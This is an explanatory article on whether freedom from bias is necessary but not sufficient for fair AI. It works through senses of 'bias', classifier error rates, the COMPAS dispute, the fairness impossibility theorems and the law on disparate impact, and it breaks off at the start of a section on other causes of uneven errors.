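# Freedom from bias as a necessary but not sufficient condition for fair AI

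## The claim and the ideas needed to understand it

Fairness in artificial intelligence concerns whether systems that score, sort or select people treat them as they should. Banks use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, employers use them to pick out job applicants, and many American courts use them to estimate who is likely to offend again. Companies and governments that publish principles for AI usually explain fairness as the absence of bias or discrimination. A more demanding claim is that freedom from bias is necessary but not sufficient for an AI system to be fair. On this view, a biased system cannot be fair, but removing the bias may not be enough to make it fair.

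The wording comes from *Navigating Fairness* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of 22 people who build AI systems. The researchers added that a fair system must also be accurate, transparent and reproducible. They combined the two ideas themselves, since ten interviewees explained fair AI as AI without bias, thirteen named some other quality, and only one did both.

According to Pant and colleagues, Jake Silberg and James Manyika had already argued, in a 2019 paper for the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, that the absence of "unwanted" bias does not justify concluding that a system is fair. The word "unwanted" allows for biases that nobody objects to. The paper mainly compared people with machines. The McKinsey Global Institute's *Tackling bias in artificial intelligence (and in humans)*, a shorter article drawn from it, summarizes where algorithms can reduce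 disparities caused by human bias and where people must watch for unfair biases that AI systems absorb and spread. That comparison sets a lower standard than fairness, because a system could be less biased than the loan officer it replaces and still treat applicants unfairly.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an official version of this claim in January 2023 in *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI: "Systems in which harmful biases are mitigated are not necessarily fair." Its example is a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use. NIST may drop that sentence, as it is revising the framework after the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects.

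### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition for fairness is something a system must have to be fair. A sufficient condition is something that guarantees fairness by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) uses the example of a locked front door. Opening the door without force requires the key, so the key is necessary. If the door also has a bolt on the inside, the key is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because the door may stay shut after someone turns the key. According to the claim, freedom from bias is likewise necessary but not sufficient, so an AI system cannot be fair without it but can have it and still be unfair.

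Saying that freedom from bias is necessary for fairness means that if a system is fair, it is free of bias, or equivalently, that if a system is biased, it is not fair. Saying that it is sufficient would mean that if a system is free of bias, it is fair. The claim is that the first statement is true and the second is false.

The two halves of the claim have very different burdens of proof. One convincing case of an unbiased but unfair system is enough to show that freedom from bias is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary covers every possible fair system, so one convincing case of a biased but fair system would refute it. People also take this half for granted more often.

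Showing that freedom from bias is not sufficient for fairness does not show what else fairness requires. For example, an unbiased system that is unfair because it makes careless mistakes does not show that fairness requires transparency. Accuracy, transparency and reproducibility each need a separate argument. Even if all three were shown to be necessary, it would not follow that an unbiased system with all three is fair, because fairness might require something else as well.

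The same encyclopedia entry also distinguishes a reason why something is so from a reason for thinking that it is so. An open door is a reason for thinking that someone used the key, but it is not why they used it. Similarly, if an AI system makes more mistakes about one group than another, that difference may be what makes the system unfair, or it may only be a sign that something else could be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that philosophers disagree about this. Brian Hedden treats one statistical measure as strictly necessary for fairness, while Deborah Hellman treats a different one, the balance between two kinds of error, as only suggestive of unfairness.

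### From data to a score to a decision

Much of the debate concerns classifiers. A classifier is a rule that uses recorded facts about a person to guess an unknown trait, such as whether a loan applicant will miss payments. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning (2023), uses X for the recorded facts and Y for the truth about the trait, with Y = 1 if the person has it and Y = 0 if not.

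A common way to build a classifier has two steps. A learning algorithm first works through past cases in which both X and Y are on record, and from these it produces a risk score, r(x). Ideally the score is the probability that a person with facts x has the trait:

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

The second step turns the score into a decision. The classifier flags everyone whose score is above a threshold, t, and clears everyone else.

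Scores do not have to come from machine learning. The textbook's example is the body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A clinic could use it as a crude score for the risk of diabetes and flag everyone above 30. A better score would give the actual rate of diabetes among people of each height and weight. The index is too high for tall people, which matters for fairness because its errors affect some groups more than others.

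Where should the threshold go? It depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Say that flagging someone who lacks the trait has a cost of c, and that clearing someone who has it has a cost of d, while correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a person with score r then has an expected cost of (1 − r) × c, and clearing the same person has an expected cost of r × d. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

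r > c / (c + d)

If a wrongful flag and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a wrongful flag is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.8. The data cannot show which mistake is worse, so every threshold includes somebody's judgement about that, even one that an engineer left at one half without thinking about it.

A score also describes many people at once. If a lender's system gives a group of applicants a score of 0.7, and seven in ten of them go on to miss payments, the score was accurate even for the three who paid on time, though they may still feel that the system got them wrong.

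Debates about bias usually compare protected groups, groups that share a characteristic on which the law restricts discrimination. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan list race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among the categories that US law recognises. The UK's Equality Act 2010 has a longer list, which includes age, pregnancy, marriage and gender reassignment, according to *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for civil servants from the Alan Turing Institute. The European Convention on Human Rights is broader still and includes language, property and political opinion. So a comparison that the law requires in one country may have no legal standing in another.

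Deleting the protected characteristic from the data does not stop a classifier from treating groups differently, because many other facts are weakly related to the characteristic and together can reveal it. For example, a person's whole browsing history can be fairly strong evidence of whether they are a woman, even though a visit to any one website is very weak evidence.

### Counting the errors

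Suppose a lender tests its classifier on 1,000 people in group A, 500 of whom miss payments on a loan. The base rate, the share of the group that really has this trait, is 50%.

| Group A | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Lacks the trait | 75 | 425 | 500 |
| Total | 375 | 625 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table, and what separates them is mainly the group of people in the denominator.

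- **Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that are correct. The classifier correctly flagged 300 people and correctly cleared 425, so its accuracy is 725 / 1,000, or 72.5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who really have the trait: 300 / 375, or 80%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of people without the trait whom the classifier wrongly flags: 75 / 500, or 15%.
- **The false negative rate** is the share of people with the trait whom the classifier misses: 200 / 500, or 40%.

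The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who would repay, so it measures how likely a reliable borrower is to be flagged. It is easy to confuse with the figure a lender is more likely to want, the share of flagged people who would have repaid. That share is 75 out of 375, or 20%, which is one minus precision. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness defines the false positive rate as a share of flagged people, although the standard definition uses people who would repay as the denominator.

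Accuracy can also mislead because it counts both kinds of mistake alike, and it can be high even when a classifier does nothing useful. If only one person in a hundred had the trait, a system that cleared everybody would be 99% accurate and would miss every case. In group A, the 72.5% accuracy hides the fact that the classifier misses two in five people with the trait but wrongly flags fewer than one in six of those without it. A lower threshold would catch some of the 200 people it now misses, but it would also wrongly flag some of the 425 it now clears.

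Such a table also assumes that the tester knows the actual outcome for everyone in it and that the prediction did not change that outcome. But a lender that refuses every flagged applicant never finds out which of them would have repaid. A school that flags a pupil as likely to drop out may step in and prevent it, which makes a good prediction look like a false alarm.

We can't tell from these numbers whether the classifier is fair to group A. If another group's false positive rate were 30%, there would be a group disparity, meaning a difference between groups in a measured rate. We would still need an argument to establish whether that disparity is wrong.

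### Two readings of the claim

The sentence "freedom from bias is necessary but not sufficient for fair AI" can be read in two ways. The moral reading is about what makes a system fair, while the descriptive reading is about what people mean by "fair" or which systems they perceive as fair.

The moral reading uses "fair" in its ordinary sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness, there is no special kind of fairness for algorithms, only the question of whether it is fair to use them in a given way. Claims about fairness in this sense are supported by arguments and examples. Scholars disagree about whether fairness is always comparative. Some think a system is unfair only if it treats some people worse than others without good reason. Others think a person can have a complaint of unfairness without pointing to anyone else, because the system judged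 them inaccurately or gave no intelligible reason. Freedom from bias, in the sense of even-handedness between people or groups, belongs to the comparative kind of fairness, while accuracy and transparency fit more naturally with the non-comparative kind. Part of the dispute over whether freedom from bias is sufficient for fairness is therefore about how to use the word, since someone who reserves "fairness" for comparisons could agree that an inaccurate, secretive system wrongs people but deny that the wrong is unfairness.

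On the descriptive reading of fairness, the evidence comes from interviews, surveys and experiments, and what counts as fair may vary from place to place. Leslie and colleagues note that the English word "fairness" has dozens of interpretations, including honesty and consistency, and is notoriously hard to translate.

Evidence for one reading can fail to support the other. Suppose the lender starts to enclose a page of explanation with every refusal, and applicants in group A then rate the system as much fairer than before. That would be good evidence that explanations raise perceived fairness. But if the page is stock text unrelated to how the classifier works, the higher ratings would give no reason to think the system had become fairer. The same 75 people in the table would still lose a loan they would have repaid, and they would now also have a false idea of why. A page with the real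 reasons might make the system fairer, but the argument for that would have to rest on what a lender owes the people it refuses, not on the ratings. The system could also become fairer without any change in the ratings, for example if the lender quietly corrected a fault that had caused many of the wrongful refusals.

Pant and colleagues move between the moral and descriptive readings without saying so. Their heading concerns what it takes "to make a fair AI/ML system", which is the moral reading. But they support it with descriptive evidence, namely what 22 practitioners understand by the term and a cited experiment on whether people perceive unbiased systems as fair.

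Anyone who thinks fairness is ultimately subjective, a matter of individual preference and cultural outlook, will see no gap between a system being judged fair and being fair. Leslie and colleagues mention this view but ground fairness instead in the equal moral status of all human beings, which does not depend on how anyone rates a system. Even on their approach, people's opinions about fairness are useful, because someone subject to a decision may notice a wrong that a theorist has missed. Such opinions are a reason to look for an argument that a system is unfair, but they do not replace that argument.

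## What counts as bias

People who discuss bias in AI use the word in at least five senses. They may mean an estimate that is systematically off, data that do not represent the people a system will be used on, a difference between groups, an unfair disadvantage, or a breach of discrimination law. Some definitions combine several of these. *Algorithmic bias*, Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, applies the term to performance that is "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate". But a system can be inaccurate without being unjust, so someone told only that a system is biased does not know whether anything is wrong with it or what the problem is.

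In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) define bias more neutrally, as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. The same system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another, so anyone who calls it biased should name the standard. In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) object that this definition is too broad, since every crime deviates from the law and would therefore count as a bias. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they say a bias occurs when a symmetry that matters in the context is broken, as when a coin lands heads more often than tails. This definition is closer to ordinary usage, but it still doesn't settle whether a particular bias is bad.

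### Statistical bias

In statistics, bias is a property of a method of estimation. It is the gap between the average estimate that the method would give over many samples, written E(estimate), and the true value:

bias = E(estimate) − true value

One wrong estimate does not show that a method is biased. An unbiased method can be far off every time, as long as its overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average.

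Statisticians sometimes choose a biased method on purpose. The average squared error of an estimate equals the square of its bias plus its variance, which measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. Accepting some bias can therefore lower the average error if it reduces the variance enough. Danks and London note that this is most useful with small samples.

Suppose 30% of borrowers in a small town miss payments, against 20% nationally, and a lender has records for only 20 people in the town. If the lender uses the rate among those 20, its estimate is unbiased, but its typical error is about 10 percentage points. If it instead averages that rate with the national one, its estimate is 5 points too low on average, but its typical error falls to about 7 points. Borrowers in this town gain from the bias because the lender underrates their risk. In a town that is safer than the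 national average, the same method would overrate borrowers' risk, and reliable ones might pay more for their loans. The size of the statistical bias is not enough to determine whether that would be unfair to them.

Whether a measurement is biased also depends on what people use it to measure. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* gives the example of the SAT, an American college admissions test. A score is an unbiased measure of how well someone takes the SAT. It can be biased only as a measure of something else, such as how well they would do at college.

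Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that developers of risk scores for defendants often measure crime by arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest offenders from one group than from another, the records will overstate the first group's crime relative to the second's, even if every record is correct.

### Unrepresentative data

Data are unrepresentative when they differ systematically from the population the system will be used on. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) describes a face recognition model trained on downloaded pictures of celebrities, which will probably work less well for groups with few celebrities. A lender's records are similarly unrepresentative of all applicants if they show repayments only for those it approved.

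Whether a dataset is representative depends on what it is used for. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car that learns only from driving in Pittsburgh. The data may be fine for driving in Pittsburgh but are unrepresentative if the manufacturer sells the car throughout the United States.

Unrepresentative data often cause statistical bias, but representative data do not guarantee that a system works equally well for everyone. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2020) illustrates this with a system that predicts college performance. Suppose that students in the majority hire SAT tutors, take the test several times and report only their best score, while students in a minority do not. The same score then means something different in each group. If one rule cannot fit both groups well, an algorithm that minimises total error will fit the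 majority because it has more students.

A perfectly representative sample would preserve that imbalance. The developers could collect extra data on minority students, which would make the sample less representative but might improve the predictions for them.

### Group disparity

A tester can establish a group disparity just by counting. Danks and London cite figures from the United States, where women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population. Either gap might be a sign of something wrong, but showing that requires a view about what the share ought to be and evidence about how the gap arose. Danks and London add that the first gap is more suspicious, because employers have a history of discriminating against women.

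Some disparities seem harmless. Waters and Honenberger describe a model that predicts prostate cancer and has a higher false positive rate for male patients than for female ones. They call this an inequality without unfairness and recommend doing nothing about it.

Groups can also be compared on many rates, and some of these cannot all be equal across groups at once except in special cases. If any group disparity counted as bias, hardly any system would be free of it.

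### Wrongful bias

The classic moral definition of bias in computing comes from *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996), which examined 17 systems in fields such as banking, medicine and law. Friedman and Nissenbaum accept that "bias" can simply mean a slant, as when a shopper avoids damaged fruit, but they reserve the term for computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. A system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone an opportunity or a good, or gives them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. An automated credit adviser is biased if it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, but not if it turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, because a lender can reasonably want to avoid them.

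A system must meet both conditions of the definition to be biased. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a random glitch that alters the credit record of an applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname. The applicant suffers unfair discrimination, but the glitch could have affected anyone and is no more likely to affect people with similar names in the future, so the system is prone to error but not biased.

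Friedman and Nissenbaum describe a systematic error that they do not count as bias because it did not involve unfairness. In the Gulf War, American forces used Patriot missiles against Iraqi Scud missiles. Because of a software error, the longer a Patriot system ran, the less precisely it located incoming Scuds. The error contributed to the deaths of at least 28 Americans in Dhahran.

"Bias in Computer Systems" divides bias into three kinds by source. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that usually exist before the system does. The paper's example is a loan-decision program that marks down applicants from low-income or high-crime neighbourhoods because its designers or the lender want to avoid certain groups on the basis of stereotypes.

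Technical bias comes from the way designers handle technical limits. In the 1980s, American Airlines and United Airlines ran Sabre and Apollo, the dominant systems that travel agents used to find flights. Each screen showed only two to five options, and agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen. The ranking favoured journeys on a single airline. If a traveller from Phoenix to London flew to New York with American, the ranking would place American's onward flight above an equivalent one on British Airways, even though the traveller had to change planes either way. Because each screen showed so few flights, even a slight preference in the ranking could lose a competitor many bookings.

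Emergent bias appears only when people use a system, often because its users differ from those the designers had in mind. For example, a cash machine that relies heavily on written instructions is biased in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read, but it might not be elsewhere.

Friedman and Nissenbaum conclude that society should judge computer systems by their freedom from bias, as well as by their reliability, accuracy and efficiency. They therefore treat accuracy as separate from freedom from bias, so on their account the Patriot was a dangerously bad system but not an unfair one. Pant and colleagues, by contrast, make accuracy part of fairness.

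### Unlawful discrimination

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (*Unlawful employment practices* in the U.S. Code) forbids employers from discriminating against anyone because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse for one of these reasons, as a hiring program would if it deducted points from applicants for being women.

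Disparate impact concerns rules that do not mention a protected characteristic but disadvantage one group more than others. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 U.S. Supreme Court decision about an electricity company that required applicants for some jobs to have a high school diploma and pass tests. *The Roots of Disparate Impact*, a summary of the doctrine's history, reports that these requirements excluded Black applicants at a substantially higher rate than white ones and were not significantly related to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. If a worker shows that a practice has a disparate impact, the employer can defend it by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A group disparity alone therefore does not make a practice unlawful.

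In European law, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2000) similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, and prohibits both. Article 2 defines each without mentioning intent. Direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim.

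The US government now disputes that an unjustified disparity should be unlawful in itself. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), a post on the blog Religion Clause, quotes the opinion's view that disparate impact should serve to "smoke out intentional discrimination". On that view, a disparity is only evidence that an employer may have discriminated intentionally. Under *Griggs*, a disparity that the employer cannot justify is unlawful even if nobody intended it.

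The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines. But National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still bring their own claims. An applicant could therefore sue over a hiring test that the EEOC would not challenge.

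Unlawful discrimination also differs from wrongful bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum regard the flight rankings as biased against certain airlines, but airlines are not a protected group, and the competitors complained to antitrust officials. The law can conflict with a statistical standard, too. Danks and London describe a developer who must either break the law by using a protected characteristic or ignore information that would improve the predictions.

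### Where the senses disagree

A system can accurately reflect an unjust world. Even if we could measure crime perfectly, so that the data had no statistical bias, Mitchell and colleagues would still call the data biased in a moral sense, because crime rates reflect injustices in society, including in how the law defines crime.

Fazelpour and Danks give a similar example about a university where racism makes minority students less likely to succeed. A model that learns from the university's records will correctly predict lower success for those students. Whether this is wrongful bias seems to depend on what the university does with the predictions. Rejecting minority applicants because of them would penalize those applicants for the university's own racism, while using them to decide who gets extra support would help minority students.

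The question is harder when the decision-maker did not cause the injustice. Suppose that past discrimination by employers has left some people poor and behind on their bills, and a bank refuses them loans. Friedman and Nissenbaum consider a consistently poor payment record a reasonable ground for refusal, which suggests that the bank's system is not biased. Someone who thinks the bank should not add to an existing injustice could accept all the same figures and still argue that the ground is inappropriate in this case, and therefore that the system is biased.

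Suppose Friedman and Nissenbaum's random glitch affected one additional reliable borrower in the lender's group A, once. The group's false positive rate would rise from 15% to 15.2%, creating a tiny group disparity if another group's rate stayed at 15%. The error would not be statistical bias, because it would not tend to recur in the same direction, or wrongful bias, because it was not systematic. Yet Friedman and Nissenbaum say the applicant suffered unfair discrimination, so even on their definition a system free of bias can treat someone unfairly.

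However, we cannot tell from one case that an error is random. If the program had corrupted the record because it could not read an accented letter, it would also corrupt the records of other people with accents in their names, and the error would be systematic.

Disparities can also favour a disadvantaged group. Danks and London discuss an algorithm that will allocate healthcare and influence the population's future. Its developers might deliberately train it on data that reflect how things ought to be, so that it does not preserve an unjust status quo. This would introduce a statistical bias in order to avoid a moral one.

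Some people think correcting an injustice is a good reason to favour a group, and they will not call an algorithm that does so wrongfully biased. Others think group membership is never an appropriate ground for a decision, and they will say the algorithm wrongs everyone outside the favoured group. In American employment law, Title VII protects "any individual", so an employer that favours applicants of one race to remove a disparity risks a disparate treatment claim from applicants of other races.

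### Why the choice of definition matters

If bias means wrongful bias, a system without it is free of one kind of unfairness by definition. The claim that a fair system must be free of bias then needs little argument, but it gives little help to someone testing a system, because they would have to know whether the system is unfair before they could tell whether it is biased.

If bias means group disparity, a tester can find it by counting, but it takes an argument to connect that disparity to fairness. Anyone who says that a fair system must have no group disparities has to explain what is unfair about the prostate cancer model. Likewise, anyone who says that a fair system must have no statistical bias has to explain what is unfair about the lender's estimate for the small town.

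The definition of bias also affects which examples count against the claim that freedom from bias is sufficient. NIST's example, the balanced system that people with disabilities cannot use, is a counterexample only if bias means a disparity in the predictions. Friedman and Nissenbaum would probably call that system biased, for the same reason as the cash machine, so it would not show that an unbiased system can be unfair.

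People easily shift from one sense of "bias" to another without noticing. Suppose a lender finds a false positive rate of 15% in each of two groups and announces that its system is free of bias. It has shown only that one group disparity is absent, but its customers may take the announcement as a promise that the system treats nobody unfairly. If a journalist instead finds a gap between the groups and reports it as bias, readers may conclude that the lender has wronged someone, even though nobody has yet argued that it did.

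## Uneven errors between racial groups

The best-known dispute about racial bias in an algorithm began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Both claims were correct, but they relied on different measures of bias. Researchers then proved that a risk score can rarely be unbiased by both measures at once.

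### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. In Broward County, Florida, most people who entered jail answered a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software turned their answers into several scores from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Northpointe designed the main score to predict whether someone would commit a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. It labelled scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

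ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters tested this score. They obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests. They counted anyone who went back to jail for a new offence within two years as a reoffender, and any score above "low" as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
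|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Cleared, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Cleared, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend nearly twice as often as white ones. Among people who did reoffend, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black ones.

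Northpointe replied that these error rates were the wrong thing to compare, and instead compared how often people with the same label went on to reoffend. According to figures ProPublica itself had published, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS flagged did reoffend. The difference is small and, if anything, suggests that a flag slightly overstated the risk of white defendants.

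Defendants flagged by the tool were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, which is what a judge wants to know about a flagged defendant. But among defendants who would not reoffend, the chance of being flagged anyway differed greatly by race, and that chance is what matters to them.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica's reporters had built their data set, which inflated the share of people who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted precision, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so extra reoffenders in the data do not affect it.

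Others objected that a score of 5 is too low to count as a flag. But *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that a large gap remained when only scores above 7 counted. The paper also cited estimates that missing a reoffender is at least 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If so, the formula for the threshold with the least expected harm puts the cutoff at a risk of 28% or lower, which favours flagging more people.

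Chouldechova also calculated the effect of this gap if courts added a fixed penalty to the sentences of flagged defendants. Among defendants who will not reoffend, the average difference in sentence length between the races would be the penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. On ProPublica's figures, if a flag added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants in this group would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants.

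### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova proved that Northpointe could not have removed the gap in errors while keeping precision equal. The proof uses only the definitions of the rates.

Take a group of N people with a base rate of p, so that p × N of them have the trait. The classifier misses a share of these equal to the false negative rate (FNR) and flags the rest:

flagged people with the trait = (1 − FNR) × p × N

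Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), fixes how many wrongful flags come with these correct ones. If precision is 80%, there is one wrongful flag for every four correct ones. In general:

flagged people without the trait = (1 − FNR) × p × N × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate (FPR) is this number divided by everyone who lacks the trait, which is (1 − p) × N people. N cancels out, leaving

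FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

A group's false positive rate depends on its base rate, precision and false negative rate. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate.

In the earlier lender example, group A has 1,000 people, 500 of whom would miss payments. Group B also has 1,000 people, but only 200 would miss payments. The classifier has the same precision (80%) and false negative rate (40%) in both groups.

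| Group B | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Lacks the trait | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is 30 / 800, or 3.75%, in group B and 15% in group A. A borrower who would repay is therefore four times as likely to be refused a loan in group A as in group B, even though flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups.

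The lender could equalise the false positive rates, but then either precision or the share of unreliable borrowers it catches would differ between the groups. If it flagged 120 reliable borrowers in group B instead of 30, and still caught the same 120 unreliable ones, precision for that group would fall to 50%. If it instead lowered group A's false positive rate to 3.75% by flagging fewer people, while keeping precision at 80%, it would catch only 75 of that group's 500 unreliable borrowers.

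In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS's overall precision of 61% and overall false negative rate of 37% had applied to both races, the formula would give false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Most of the gap ProPublica found is therefore expected from those base rates. But the formula does not show why the base rates differ, or whether arrests measure them well.

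The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if precision is 100%, since perfect precision means that no one in either group is wrongly flagged.

### Parity measures

A parity measure is a test that a system passes when a chosen rate is equal or nearly equal across groups. ProPublica and Northpointe in effect applied different parity measures. The lender's classifier passes only one of the three below.

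| Parity measure | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people flagged | 37.5% | 15% |
| Equalized odds | The false positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |
| | and the false negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| Predictive parity | Precision | 80% | 80% |

Demographic parity does not depend on whether the flags are correct. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring and admissions, where an organisation may want to take people from different groups in equal proportion, but finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. COMPAS was far from meeting it, flagging 59% of the Black defendants and 35% of the white ones.

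These measures apply to decisions, while calibration within groups applies to the scores behind them. It requires a given score to correspond to the same actual frequency of the predicted outcome in every group. If 70% of the people in group A with a certain score miss payments, so must 70% of the people in group B with that score. Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity, because a flag covers everyone above the threshold, and one group's flagged members may have higher scores than the other's.

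Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of the conflict that concerns scores and so does not depend on where anyone puts the threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within groups, and a score of 0.7 means that 70% of the people with that score have the trait.
- People without the trait have the same average score in both groups.
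- People with the trait have the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions resemble equalized odds. The theorem is that a set of scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

A short calculation shows why. Call the average score of people without the trait x and the average score of people with it y. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group must equal its base rate, so

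(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

which we can rearrange as

x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation holds for both only when y is 1 and x is 0. Everyone with the trait then has a score of 1 and everyone without it has a score of 0, so prediction is perfect.

When the base rates are equal, the lender could meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score. That score would be useless for choosing borrowers, but more informative scores may also meet them.

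Requiring only rough equality does not help much either, because Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem also covers scores that people assign by judgement, so a court could not avoid the conflict by returning to human estimates of risk.

### One threshold, different error rates

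The theorem does not establish which measure is worth keeping. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that unequal error rates are often poor evidence of discrimination. Their main reason is infra-marginality, a statistical effect in which error rates can differ because risk is distributed differently in each group, even when the decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard.

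For example, suppose the lender's classifier gives only three scores, all calibrated, and the lender flags anyone who scores above 0.5.

| Risk score | Decision | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Flag | 375 | 150 |
| 0.4 | Clear | 500 | 200 |
| 0 | Clear | 125 | 650 |

These numbers produce exactly the errors in the earlier tables. Two people with the same score get the same decision whatever their group, and the score means the same thing for both. Group A still has four times the false positive rate, because more of its members have a score of 0.8 and far fewer have a score of 0.

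The "margin" is the threshold. To find out whether the lender is stricter with group A, we would check whether it refuses people in group A who are close to the threshold but accepts people in group B with the same risk. The false positive rate instead averages over everyone who would repay, including the 650 people in group B whom no sensible lender would refuse. A high rate may mean that a group faces a stricter threshold, or only that more of its members are high-risk.

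A group's false positive rate can fall while its situation gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start to pursue minor drug offences, mostly against Black people, and that courts release these new defendants before trial because they pose little risk of violence. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall because the denominator would include more harmless people, but Black people would not be better off.

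Corbett-Davies and Goel also built their own model of violent reoffending from the Broward County data, where the police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. With a single threshold of 25%, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants, although the model predicted reoffending about equally well in both groups. The chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender was 76% among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants.

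They then deliberately made the model worse by giving high-risk and low-risk Black defendants the same score. The false positive rates became equal only when that 76% had fallen to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who cared only about equal false positive rates could therefore achieve this by discarding information about Black defendants.

The other way to equalise the rates is to use a different threshold for each race. In this example, the pair of thresholds that did so with the least overall loss was 17% and 31%. The paper assigns the lower threshold to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, since closing the gap requires the lower, stricter threshold for white defendants, as the paper's own discussion assumes. Whether anyone has a moral duty to equalise the rates despite that loss is a separate question.

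### Other causes of uneven errors

The infra-marginality explanation depends on the scores reflecting people's real risk. If they do not, a gap in errors may come from a fault in the data or the model.

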